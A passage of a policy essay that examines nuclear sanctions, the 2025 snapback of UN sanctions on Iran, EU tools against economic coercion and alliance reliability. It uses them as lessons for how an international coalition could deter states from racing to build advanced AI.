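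Whether sanctions deter a test depends partly on how long the government expects them to last, because the country keeps its bomb after they end. Suppose a test is worth 10 units to a government and sanctions take away 4 units a year. If the government expects them to last three years, it expects to lose 12 units and has no reason to test. If it expects them to last six months, it expects to lose only 2, so it tests even if it is certain they will begin. There is no evidence that India or Pakistan predicted how quickly Congress would relax the sanctions, but a government considering a test today can look up what happened.

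The law also gave India and Pakistan no way to earn relief from the sanctions. In June 1998 the administration asked them to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, stop producing material for weapons and refrain from deploying nuclear weapons, among other things. It eased the sanctions without getting most of what it asked for, and neither country has signed the treaty. Congress did provide that the 1999 waivers would lapse if either country tested again. Neither has, though they may have had no need to.

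The US treatment of Pakistan set a particularly bad example. In late 1998 Clinton agreed to pay Pakistan $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods for the undelivered fighters. The Arms Control Association concludes that 17 months after testing, Pakistan was better off under American non-proliferation law than at any time since 1990. A separate law on military coups still blocked most aid, but another government could reasonably conclude that testing had brought Pakistan more relief than not testing.

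### States that never start

Two governments tested despite the law, but their tests are little evidence of how many others it discouraged. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred states from starting them. He dates this success from the late 1970s, when Congress passed legislation that made the threat of sanctions credible.

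Successful threats of sanctions are hard to see because of a selection effect. Suppose ten governments are tempted to start a nuclear weapons programme and the threat of sanctions stops eight. The other two go ahead, and the sanctions fail to change their minds. A study of only the sanctions that were imposed would show two failures and no successes, although the threat worked in eight cases out of ten. The states that go ahead are usually those that want the weapon most or have the least to lose.

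India first tested in 1974, and Pakistan's programme also predates the Glenn Amendment, so both belong to the group that Miller does not expect sanctions to stop. Their 1998 tests show that a penalty that is certain to follow does not stop every government, but they cannot refute his claim about states that never started a programme. Venkataraman's account suggests that outside pressure can also delay a determined state, perhaps by 15 years in India's case, although he spoke of international pressure in general, not American law in particular.

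Deterred states are difficult to identify because a country without a weapons programme may never have wanted one, or may rely on an ally's protection. Miller's argument therefore needs evidence that particular governments considered a programme and held back for fear of sanctions. In an ISSF roundtable on his later book *Stopping the Bomb*, Julia MacDonald found his case for the role of sanctions convincing and well supported.

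The quick retreat from sanctions in 1998 is a harder problem for Miller's argument than the tests. If legislation made the threat credible, later threats should have become less credible after Congress dismantled it. Since then, North Korea is the only new country to have tested, and Morrow and Carriere had already noted that it was too isolated for the Glenn Amendment to affect its incentives. This record could mean that the threat still works, but it could also mean that few other governments want to test.

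If AI follows the nuclear pattern Miller describes, a coalition's threat of sanctions would be more likely to keep other countries from starting a race to superintelligence than to stop the United States or China, which already have advanced programmes. Deterring newcomers also depends on what they get for holding back. Miller (2019) recommends making relief from sanctions prompt and meaningful when a state accepts a bargain, and sometimes lifting penalties for unrelated disputes as well.

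## The return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offered the kind of relief that Miller recommends. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The Council also agreed in advance that if a party to the agreement complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Diplomats call this arrangement "snapback". No government could relax it on its own, whereas the US Congress relaxed the Glenn Amendment within nine weeks. The sanctions returned on schedule in September 2025, but by then Iran had been breaching its limits for six years, and Russia and China have since refused to apply the sanctions.

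### What Iran promised

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. In July 2015 Iran concluded the agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. It accepted these main limits on enrichment:

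| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of enriched uranium compound, containing about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Fordow, an underground site | No enrichment | 15 years |

The American ambassador told the Council that Iran would give up two-thirds of its centrifuges and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium (UN, 2015). Iran had held enough uranium for ten weapons and would keep a fraction of the amount needed for one. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make the material for a bomb, instead of two or three months.

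These limits resemble research thresholds, because inspectors can measure the activities they cover and Iran would cross them well before it had a weapon.

### How the veto changed sides

A resolution of the fifteen-member Security Council needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. Imposing sanctions normally requires such a resolution, so Russia or China can protect the target with a veto.

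Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, reverses the question:

1. A state that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

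The same events in the Council therefore have opposite results:

| What happens | Vote to impose sanctions | Vote to keep sanctions lifted |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent member vetoes the resolution | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Seven members withhold their support | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| The Council never votes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, because sanctions could return without a new resolution. To extend sanctions relief, they needed nine votes without a veto from Britain, France or the United States. Germany could start the countdown to renewed sanctions, but it had no veto, so it needed other states to oppose relief or withhold support.

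A state only has to believe that a breach has occurred to file a complaint, and no court or inspectorate has to confirm it first. The rule is therefore similar to the one-vote rule in Aambø's model and carries the same risk of false alarms. The resolution reduces that risk slightly because the complaining state can stop the process by reporting within the 30 days that the problem has been solved.

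Russia and China could accept this in 2015 partly because snapback would restore sanctions they had already approved; both had voted for the main sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. An AI coalition has no old sanctions to restore, so to copy the arrangement it would have to adopt penalties first and then suspend them for states that accept inspection. Governments may also be reluctant to repeat the arrangement, since the Council declared that the agreement's provisions set no precedent for other states.

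Resolution 2231 also limits the cost to businesses. The returning sanctions do not apply to contracts signed beforehand, as long as the work is consistent with the agreement, Resolution 2231 and the earlier resolutions. This makes it a little easier for a government whose companies trade with Iran to let the sanctions return.

### Iran's breaches

The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept its commitments. It also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, so the European governments could not deliver much of the trade Iran had expected. In the terms used earlier, the assurance failed before the threat did, because Iran had stayed below the thresholds and lost most of its reward anyway. A year later it began to exceed them:

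| Date | What Iran did | What the agreement allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the stockpile limit and enriched to about 4.5 per cent | 300 kg and 3.67 per cent |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | None at that site |
| January 2020 | Announced that it would no longer limit its centrifuges | 5,060 enriching uranium |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
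| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
| June 2025 | Held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent | None above 3.67 per cent |

By June 2025 the IAEA put Iran's total stockpile at nearly 9,900 kg of uranium, almost 50 times the limit. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*, an Associated Press report, describes enrichment to 60 per cent as a short technical step from weapons grade. A joint European statement on the website of the German Federal Foreign Office put the highly enriched part of the stockpile at more than nine "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb.

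Governments still disagree about who is to blame. At a Council meeting in September 2025, China's delegate said American pressure had left Iran no choice but to scale back its compliance, while France's delegate said Iran had chosen to stop carrying out its commitments. The American sanctions explain the first breaches fairly well, since small, reversible steps were a way to demand the trade that the sanctions were blocking, but they explain the later breaches less well. The FCDO's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* notes that Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and the British government sees no credible civilian reason for it.

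### The American attempt in 2020

The United States was the first government to try snapback, although it had already left the agreement. In August 2020 it notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. It argued in a letter circulated by the UN (2020) that the agreement was a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it could not alter American rights under a binding resolution. Resolution 2231 does list the United States by name among the participants.

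Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the claim, and the Council's president declined to act on the notification. Read literally, the mechanism needs no vote, and the United States announced on 19 September 2020 that the sanctions had returned. Hardly any other government applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

An automatic clause therefore still depends on other states accepting that whoever triggered it was entitled to. The drafters removed the need for a vote on the sanctions, but they did not say what rights a participant would keep if it stopped participating. A coalition that sets penalties for AI research would need to say whether a signatory that leaves can still trigger them, because a signatory might leave to pursue the research itself and then accuse a rival.

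### Why the Europeans waited

From July 2019, Britain, France and Germany could have used the clause, and nobody doubted that they were still participants. In January 2020 they opened the agreement's own dispute procedure, which can end in a complaint to the Council. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's practice, notes widespread reports that they did so to preserve the agreement. They let the procedure run on without making a complaint. In late 2020, according to a report reproduced by Iran Watch, the remaining participants acknowledged that the United States might return and said they were ready to help. Talks in 2021 and 2022 failed to restore the agreement.

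The size of the penalty was one likely reason for the delay. Snapback restored all six earlier resolutions at once, so states could not use it to restore only some of the sanctions for a small breach, such as enriching uranium to 4.5 per cent when the limit was 3.67. The Council had also noted Iran's warning that it would treat snapback as freeing it to stop performing its commitments. The Arms Control Association's *Averting a Nuclear Crisis with Iran Post-Snapback* adds that snapback would formally end the agreement.

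Suppose the agreement is worth 10 units to the Europeans when Iran observes it fully, and snapback would leave them with sanctions worth 3 and no agreement. If a breach lowers the agreement's value to 9, the Europeans still do better by keeping it than by triggering snapback. The same is true of each further breach until Iran has removed seven units' worth of limits. This problem of small steps also weakens threats of sabotage, and it is worse when the only available response is the largest one. A series of smaller, increasing penalties, like the one in the middle-power agreement, might have given the Europeans a response they could use in 2019.

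A penalty that can be used only once is also valuable as a threat. Suppose triggering snapback is worth 3 units whenever it happens, and each year of waiting brings a one-in-five chance of a settlement worth 10. Waiting a year and triggering only if the talks fail is then worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4

minus the harm from another year of enrichment. Waiting is better as long as that harm is below 1.4 units. But the same calculation applies the next year and the year after, so a government that reasons this way keeps putting off the trigger for as long as it can.

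The three governments complained on 28 August 2025 because snapback was about to expire. It was due to lapse with Resolution 2231 on 18 October, and the process takes 30 days, so they had to complain by mid-September. After the lapse, the limits on Iran's uranium stockpile and enrichment level would have continued for about five more years, but with no automatic penalty for breaking them.

The war of June 2025 also left the Europeans much less of the agreement to preserve. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran did not restore their previous access. The Europeans might have acted for that reason even without a deadline, but the timing suggests that the deadline mattered a great deal.

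Britain, France and Germany kept bargaining as the deadline approached. DW reports that they threatened in an August letter to trigger snapback if there was no satisfactory solution by the end of the month. After filing their complaint, they offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned seriously to negotiations. Britain told the Security Council that Iran had not taken these steps.

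Iran also knew when the clause would expire. If a target expects a response only shortly before expiry, a ten-year clause gives it several years in which breaches are fairly safe. If sanctions relief lapsed every year unless the signatories renewed it, they would have to decide more often. But the relief would also be worth less to the target, because companies will not invest in a country that may be under sanctions again in twelve months.

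### The votes of September 2025

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required resolution on 8 September, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. On 19 September the resolution received four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China for a six-month delay also received only four votes. The six resolutions came back into force on 27 September at 8 p.m. New York time.

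Supporters of relief were five votes short each time, so no veto was needed to defeat them. The outcome still depended on the Council voting on relief rather than on new sanctions. The nine members who voted against relief on 19 September would have been exactly enough to adopt new sanctions in an ordinary vote, but Russia or China could have vetoed them.

In a statement on 28 August, the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) objected that the Europeans had bypassed the agreement's dispute procedure. Russia claimed that the Europeans had lost the right to complain by violating the agreement themselves. According to the UN summary of the meeting on 19 September, Britain answered that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant.

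The wording of Resolution 2231 favours Britain, because it only encourages participants to use the dispute procedure and starts the 30 days at the notification. But under the agreement itself, a complaint should describe the good-faith efforts made to exhaust that procedure, and the Europeans had started it more than five years earlier. The objection is therefore weak but not frivolous, and it gave Russia and China a legal reason to refuse when refusing also suited their interests.

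### Law and execution

The restored resolutions ban the supply of arms and missile technology to Iran and freeze certain assets. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* notes that they also forbid Iran to enrich any uranium. Britain, France and Germany hold that the UN Charter obliges every member to comply, but RFE/RL (2025) reports that Russia's delegate told the Security Council "there has been no snapback".

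Each position is consistent if you accept its premise. Resolution 2231 cancels its own expiry if the old sanctions have returned. If the European complaint was valid, the resolution never lapsed and the sanctions remain binding. If it was invalid, the resolution and the sanctions ended on 18 October 2025. Iran still maintained that they had ended in a letter of 2 December 2026, quoted in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*. No court has ruled on the dispute.

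Even a valid return in law leaves much for others to do. Snapback could restore the text of the sanctions without anybody's cooperation, but most of the work of applying them needs it:

| Part of the response | What it depends on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The six resolutions | Nothing further | Binding according to Western governments, void according to Russia, China and Iran |
| The sanctions committee | Members agreeing on a chair | In existence, but without a chair when the Council voted in September |
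| The panel of experts | Approved members and a renewed mandate | Never began work and has now ended |
| Arms embargo and asset freezes | Each government's own action | Applied by Western governments, rejected by Russia and China |
| Nuclear inspection | Iran granting access | Possible only at the Bushehr power station |

The committee is supposed to report to the Council every 90 days. Russia and China have blocked its reports and, in March 2026, the Council's entire monthly programme of work. They could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because permanent members cannot veto procedural votes such as those on the agenda. They lost agenda votes 11 to 2 in March, June and October.

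The panel of experts was meant to investigate violations. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members, but Russia and China rejected eight candidates, according to diplomats cited in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (The National, 2026). The panel's mandate also needed renewal after a year. On 17 September 2026, eleven Security Council members voted to renew it, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution.

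The reversed veto protected the sanctions but not the panel that would monitor them. The panel would still stop unless the Council voted to continue it, so an ordinary veto was enough to end it. Security Council Report had relayed warnings in 2025 that Russia and China might obstruct the committee and panel. The drafters could have let the panel continue until the Council voted to close it, and let the Secretary-General appoint its members if the Council could not agree. An AI agreement with automatic penalties would need to protect its inspectors in the same way.

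France said it would study how to make sure the sanctions are enforced. The report carried by NDTV mentions one possibility, a monitoring team outside the Council like the one several governments set up after Russia ended the panel on North Korea in 2024. By October the United States was promoting such a body for Iran, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). It would not need Russian or Chinese votes, but neither country would likely accept its findings.

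### How much the refusals matter

Governments that support snapback have acted on it. The European Union restored its own wider sanctions, including a ban on buying Iranian oil, within two days. The foreign ministers of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, declared their support in Global Affairs Canada's *G7 Foreign Ministers Statement on Iran Sanctions Snapback* (2025). The UN measures added little to the severe sanctions the United States already had.

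American officials accuse Russia of breaking the arms embargo. According to an editorial by VOA, the American government's broadcaster, Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The claim comes from one side of the dispute, and the panel that could have investigated it never began work. China, by contrast, was buying most of Iran's oil exports when the sanctions returned, and could continue without breaching them because the UN resolutions never banned buying Iranian oil.

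A country's refusal to apply sanctions weakens some measures more than others. If Iran keeps 80 per cent of its foreign assets in countries that apply an asset freeze, it loses the use of that 80 per cent. But if countries that make 80 per cent of the world's arms stop selling to Iran, it can buy from the remaining suppliers and may only face less choice and higher prices. AI chips resemble arms in this respect, although so few companies make the best ones that a handful of governments might be able to cut off the supply.

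A target has to consider every stage between its breach and the actual harm. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody complains within a year, an ordinary Council vote would then impose sanctions one time in ten, and states carry out half of what the Council orders. The target should expect 1 per cent of the full penalty:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01

A reversed veto makes the sanctions certain once somebody complains, which raises the expected penalty tenfold, to 10 per cent of the full penalty. It is still that low because complaints are rare and the sanctions are only partly carried out.

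Iran's conduct since September 2025 gives little reason to hope that the sanctions would bring it back to compliance. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi had agreed new inspection arrangements with the IAEA shortly before the sanctions returned, and Iran then moved to suspend those arrangements. More than a year later, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors still could not verify the 440 kg of highly enriched uranium (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). Bushehr was the only site where they were working.

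It is hard to say how much of this the sanctions caused. Iran had already restricted inspections after the attacks of June 2025, and a second war with Israel and the United States was more than six months old by September 2026. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its inspection obligations, its first such referral in twenty years. The Council can discuss the referral, but any new penalty would need an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

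## Europe's answer to pressure on a single member

Russia and China weakened the sanctions on Iran by refusing to apply them. A target can also break a coalition by hurting one member until it gives way, as in the six-state example earlier. China tried something similar against Lithuania in 2021. Lithuania had not joined any sanctions against China, but it belonged to the European Union, and the other 26 members had to decide how far to treat pressure on Lithuania as pressure on themselves.

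### Lithuania and the Taiwanese office

The dispute began when Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius. China, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, objected to the name because most such offices refer only to Taipei. It expelled Lithuania's ambassador, and its customs authorities began rejecting Lithuanian goods. TRT World's *EU drops WTO case against China* reports that China repeatedly denied ordering an official ban. According to USTR's *U.S. Third Party Executive Summary*, the United States, a third party in the later legal case, thought the EU's evidence pointed to a single unwritten decision to restrict trade for as long as the office kept its name.

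Trade fell very quickly. The table uses figures from the South China Morning Post's *EU suspends WTO dispute with China over alleged economic coercion of Lithuania*, with the second and fourth rows calculated from its percentages.

| Period | Chinese imports from Lithuania |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | $43.1 million |
| December 2021 | About $3.8 million |
| December 2023 | $14.2 million |
| All of 2020 | About $486 million |
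| All of 2023 | $134 million |

Lithuania's exports to China fell by about 91 per cent in the first year. But China had bought only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports, so Lithuania could survive the loss.

The pressure on other countries' companies was potentially more harmful. *WT/DS610*, the European Commission's page on the legal case, lists import restrictions on multinational companies that used Lithuanian inputs. If a German manufacturer earns 100 units in China and can replace its Lithuanian parts for an extra half a unit, it will replace them, and Lithuania will lose a customer in Germany as well as its customers in China. The manufacturer also has a reason to ask its government to settle the dispute. China could thus use its trade with a large member to hurt a small one, and the large member would lose almost nothing as long as it went along.

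A target could use the same method against an AI coalition. An American or Chinese developer might refuse to serve any company that ran its software in a particular member's data centres, and most companies could easily move to another member's.

### A complaint without a ruling

The EU helped mainly by filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Commission, the EU's executive, also approved Lithuanian state aid for affected companies, but the money was Lithuania's own.

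The EU started its WTO case against China's trade restrictions on Lithuania in January 2022. Third World Network, a research group that follows the WTO, reports that talks with China on 14 and 15 March failed and that the EU then asked for a panel to judge the dispute. In January 2024 the EU suspended the case for what the Commission called technical reasons. LRT's *EU suspends WTO dispute against China's trade restrictions on Lithuania* (2024) explains that a case lapses after twelve months of suspension. The panel therefore resumed work on 24 January 2025, and the EU asked it to stop again three days later. LRT's *EU once again asks to suspend WTO case over China's trade* (2025) attributes the second suspension to the Commission lawyers' difficulty in proving that China had imposed the restrictions.

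The EU dropped the case in December 2025, nearly four years after starting it. It told the WTO that trade had resumed and that it had met its key objectives, according to Third World Network. Lithuania did not object, but its foreign ministry pointed out that China still restricted five categories of Lithuanian exports and had sanctions on two Lithuanian banks, Via Baltica's *Lithuania* reports. No panel ever decided whether China had broken the rules.

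Trade statistics showed Lithuania's loss within weeks, but its cause was still hard to prove three years later. A coalition that compensates members only after proving who hurt them may therefore pay much too late. It could instead pay any member whose exports to the target fell by more than half within three months of a joint response. It would sometimes pay for a fall that had another cause, but that mistake would only waste money, whereas responding to a false alarm about a breach would punish an innocent state.

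### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The Commission proposed its own tool against economic coercion in December 2021, while Chinese customs were turning Lithuanian goods away. It came into force two years later as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The regulation defines coercion as applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member adopt, change or drop a particular decision. A superpower's tariffs on Dutch goods would appear to qualify if they were meant to make the Netherlands leave an AI agreement.

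| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the suspected coercion | The Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Decide formally that it is coercion | The Council, where member governments vote | 8 weeks, or normally 10 at most |
| Seek a settlement and assess whether countermeasures are needed | The Commission | Normally up to 6 months |
| Approve countermeasures | The Commission, with the support of a committee of member governments | Not fixed |
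| Put them into effect | The Commission sets the date | Normally within 3 months |

If each step took all the time allowed, countermeasures would begin about 15 months after the Commission opened its examination. The Commission can move faster, and in urgent cases it can skip the final warning to the other country.

The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. No single government can block the decision, because even Germany has less than a fifth of the population. The Council can decide by majority because the regulation rests on the EU's powers over trade. Ordinary EU sanctions belong to foreign policy, where one government can usually block them.

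Governments vote a second time on the countermeasures themselves. The Commission cannot adopt its plan if the committee has no qualified majority for or against it. A government that wants to avoid offending China or the United States can therefore help block the plan without voting against it, since an abstention makes both majorities harder to reach.

The regulation lists ten kinds of countermeasure, including tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment, banking and intellectual property. The Commission must prefer those most likely to end the coercion and least harmful inside the EU, taking into account whether European buyers can find other suppliers. It must suspend them if the other country suspends its coercion, which gives that country a reason to stop.

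The EU can also approve countermeasures in response to a threat, to take effect on the day the other country carries it out. This is a matched response in the full sense, because the EU decides to respond before any harm occurs.

The instrument is a weaker deterrent because countermeasures must not exceed the injury to the EU, although the Commission also considers how grave the coercion is. In 2023 Lithuania's exports to China were about $350 million below their 2020 level. Even if China caused the whole drop, that loss, excluding losses through other countries' supply chains, is about a third of the EU's trade deficit with China on a single day in 2026. If frightening other governments away from Taiwan is worth more to China than that, even a certain response of equal size would not deter it.

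### Why the EU has not used it

As of November 2026, the EU had never used the instrument, according to denar.mk's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, which relays a Politico report. The strongest calls to use it have concerned the United States. When President Trump imposed broad tariffs in 2025, France and others wanted to keep the option open, but the EU suspended its planned tariffs on American goods and negotiated a trade deal.

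The next dispute fitted the regulation much better. In January 2026 Trump threatened additional tariffs of 10 per cent over Greenland, a Danish territory that he wanted to acquire. Antena 3's *Macron vrea "activarea instrumentului anti-coerciție" al UE împotriva SUA* reported that President Macron would ask the EU to activate its anti-coercion instrument, and the European Parliament also called for this. The Commission chose to negotiate, and Trump later softened his threat. Newsmax's *EU's Engagement With US on Greenland Continuing at All Levels* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Olof Gill as saying that "just mentioning the possibility of its use can have the desired effect".

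Gill may have been right, but the episode is weak evidence for his claim. Trump also had to consider relations within NATO and the reaction of investors, and nobody outside his circle knows what changed his mind. An unused threat can also become less effective if the other side concludes that the EU will always find a reason to wait.

In February the American Supreme Court ruled that many of Trump's tariffs were illegal, and he replaced them with a general tariff of 10 per cent. French officials raised the instrument again, according to Geo News' *France says EU has the tools to hit back at Trump*. The case for using it would have been harder to make this time, because the regulation covers attempts to force a particular decision, and a tariff on every country is not obviously meant to force one from the EU.

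The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, published in November 2026, offers an explanation for the hesitation. It counts 27 public episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest episode directly affected seven members, less than half the 15 needed for a finding, and 12 members do not appear in the list. So in every case, a finding would have needed votes from governments that the coercion had largely spared. Those governments could expect to share in any retaliation, and many would gain little by voting for the finding.

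Lukas Schaupp proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control of the response. The Commission would have to open an examination when published indicators were met. This seems sensible, since a finding harms nobody by itself and is mainly a question of fact. But a government that expected a costly response would probably put pressure on the Commission instead.

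### Putting the burden on those who want to stop

On 5 October 2026 the leaders of France and Germany proposed a rapid-response tool, according to The Straits Times' *France, Germany push for EU rapid-response trade tool* (2026). At present, 13 governments can prevent a finding by abstaining. Under the proposal, the Commission could act unless a qualified majority, which requires at least 15 governments, voted against the response, so 13 abstentions would have no effect. The change resembles the reversed vote that brought back the UN sanctions on Iran.

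German officials called the Franco-German proposal a "second-strike weapon", to be used only in response to economic coercion. They said it could be used even against the United States, according to reporter.gr's *Γερμανία και Γαλλία προτείνουν νέο «όπλο»*. The Commission is due to present its own proposal on 9 December. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) reports that it would let the Commission restrict access to the European market before completing an investigation. That would save months but increase the risk of penalising a country for something it had not done.

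Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, doubt that the EU needs another instrument against coercion. They think it already has the tools, and that the constraint is whether its members agree to use them. They add that new tools may not be ready until well into 2027. They are right that no procedure can replace political will, but a voting rule affects how much will is needed. Many governments would tolerate a response they would not want to vote for, and the Franco-German rule requires only their tolerance. The Commission would still have to be willing to propose a response.

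### Ways to share the cost

Joint countermeasures punish the country applying the pressure but do not help exporters that have lost their market. Under the regulation, the EU may demand reparation from that country and consider passing it on to the companies that suffered. Those companies would have to wait for the country to pay, which could take years or never happen.

A compensation fund would pay sooner. The Commission is working on a "solidarity instrument" to cushion the impact of Chinese retaliation and help companies find other suppliers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares economic protection measures in case of trade war with China*. When that article appeared in July 2026, the size of the fund was undecided, and governments were negotiating the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034.

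Compensating Lithuania would have been cheap. Even if the fund had replaced all $350 million of the exports missing in 2023, it would have cost less than a dollar for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. The true loss was smaller, because companies saved the cost of making goods they didn't sell, and some sold their goods elsewhere. But a fund large enough for Lithuania would be far too small for Germany, whose exports to China are worth tens of billions of euros. A target that knew the size of the fund could choose a member whose losses the fund could not cover.

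Compensation can also make a member less careful. Lithuania's partners could reasonably ask why they should pay for a dispute over a name Lithuania chose. If the fund covered only 80 per cent of losses, a government would still have a reason to avoid needless quarrels. An AI coalition should have less of this problem, since the retaliation would follow a response that all its members had agreed to.

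Replacement markets reduce the loss itself, which leaves the fund less to cover. If the target stops buying 60 units of goods from a member, the member loses all 60 if it has no other buyers, but only 24 if it can sell two-thirds of the goods elsewhere at a 10 per cent discount. Coalition members could prepare for this by lowering tariffs on each other's goods. At a discussion described in IEP Bocconi's *Trade and Economic Coercion* (2026), the WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, made a related point about the EU's trade agreement with Japan. Lower European duties help Japanese companies compete with American ones in Europe, whether or not Washington changes its own tariffs.

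Finally, a coalition can assign each member the measure that harms the target most relative to its cost. At the same event Cecilia Malmström, a former EU trade commissioner, recalled that in 2018 the EU put tariffs on Kentucky bourbon and Harley-Davidson motorcycles. The tariffs sent a political signal in the United States and cost European consumers little. The table illustrates the idea with invented numbers for three members.

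| Member and its special measure | Harm to the target | Cost to the member |
|---|---|---|
| A stops exporting a rare machine | 10 | 4 |
| B closes its market to the target's services | 6 | 2 |
| C freezes the target's assets | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 7 |

If all three members instead imposed the same tariff, and each tariff did 3 units of harm at a cost of 3, the coalition would do 9 units of harm at a cost of 9. Assigning each member a separate measure does more than twice as much harm at a lower cost. It also makes defection easier to see, because each member has one named task.

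The drawback is that A bears more than half of the total cost and provides half of the harm. The others could together pay A about 1.7 units to even out the cost, but they could not replace the machine if A withdrew. The target would know which government to press. An AI coalition that relied on the Netherlands to withhold chipmaking machines would be in this position, so it would need to protect the Netherlands better than it protects members with less important tasks.

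### Collective resilience

Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, proposes in *Collective Resilience* (2023) that countries China has pressured or might pressure make a standing promise to retaliate together if China acts against any one of them. They would restrict exports of goods that China depends on them for. China has an advantage over each country separately because of the size of its market, but it gets some of its own imports mainly from a few suppliers.

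In a lecture reported by Financial News (2026), Cha has since counted more than 600 cases of such pressure by China over 25 years, affecting 18 countries and 470 companies. This is far more than Schaupp's 27 episodes, partly because Cha includes companies and countries outside the EU. According to Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade*, which presents his 2026 book, the cases also include pressure on individuals.

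The case for a joint promise is strongest for countries that export heavily to China. CSIS's *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics* cites a 2022 warning by the Chinese ambassador to New Zealand not to take for granted a relationship in which China buys nearly a third of the country's exports. New Zealand alone could do little in return. The text also argues that a country's willingness to join supply-chain coalitions or help defend Taiwan depends on how much it fears Chinese retaliation.

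Drezner, a political scientist who studies sanctions, questions whether the danger justifies such an aggressive response. He observes that most of the countries China has targeted have not shifted their alliances much and have made symbolic concessions at best. If China gains so little, a modest penalty might deter it, or none might be needed. But his observation leaves out governments that avoided offending China in the first place, and they may have given up more than the countries China punished.

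Katada (2026), a professor of international relations in California, objects to retaliation itself. She thinks the remedy for lopsided dependence is to trade with more countries and keep expanding networks, which can benefit everyone involved. Diversification is safer, and it works without anyone carrying out a threat. But it is slow, and it does not penalize the country using coercion. The two approaches are more compatible than Katada suggests, since a member with other customers is better able to take part in retaliation.

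A more practical problem is that the goods China needs most may also be the ones a member would find hardest to withhold. China gets well over half of its imported iron ore from Australia, and iron ore is Australia's largest export, so an embargo would hurt both countries badly. If China put pressure on Lithuania, it would have good reason to doubt that Australia would accept that damage for a country on the other side of the world.

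### How often partners keep their promises

Military alliances offer the longest record of states promising to accept losses for one another. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), by Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell, found that allies kept their promises about 75 per cent of the time when war tested them between 1816 and 1944. An earlier study, which asked broadly whether allies fought alongside each other, had put the figure at 27 per cent. Leeds and her co-authors read the treaties and checked whether each state had done what it promised, which might be to stay neutral or to help only against a named enemy.

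*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the record to 2003 and found that allies kept their commitments about 50 per cent of the time. The rate was 66 per cent for the years before 1945, fairly close to the older result, but only 22 per cent for the years since.

Attackers tend to choose victims whose allies look unreliable, so the most dependable promises are seldom tested. The low recent figure therefore does not mean that four out of five modern alliances are worthless. The same selection effect hides successful threats of sanctions. If NATO's supporters are right, for example, the alliance has deterred attacks that would otherwise have tested its members' promises.

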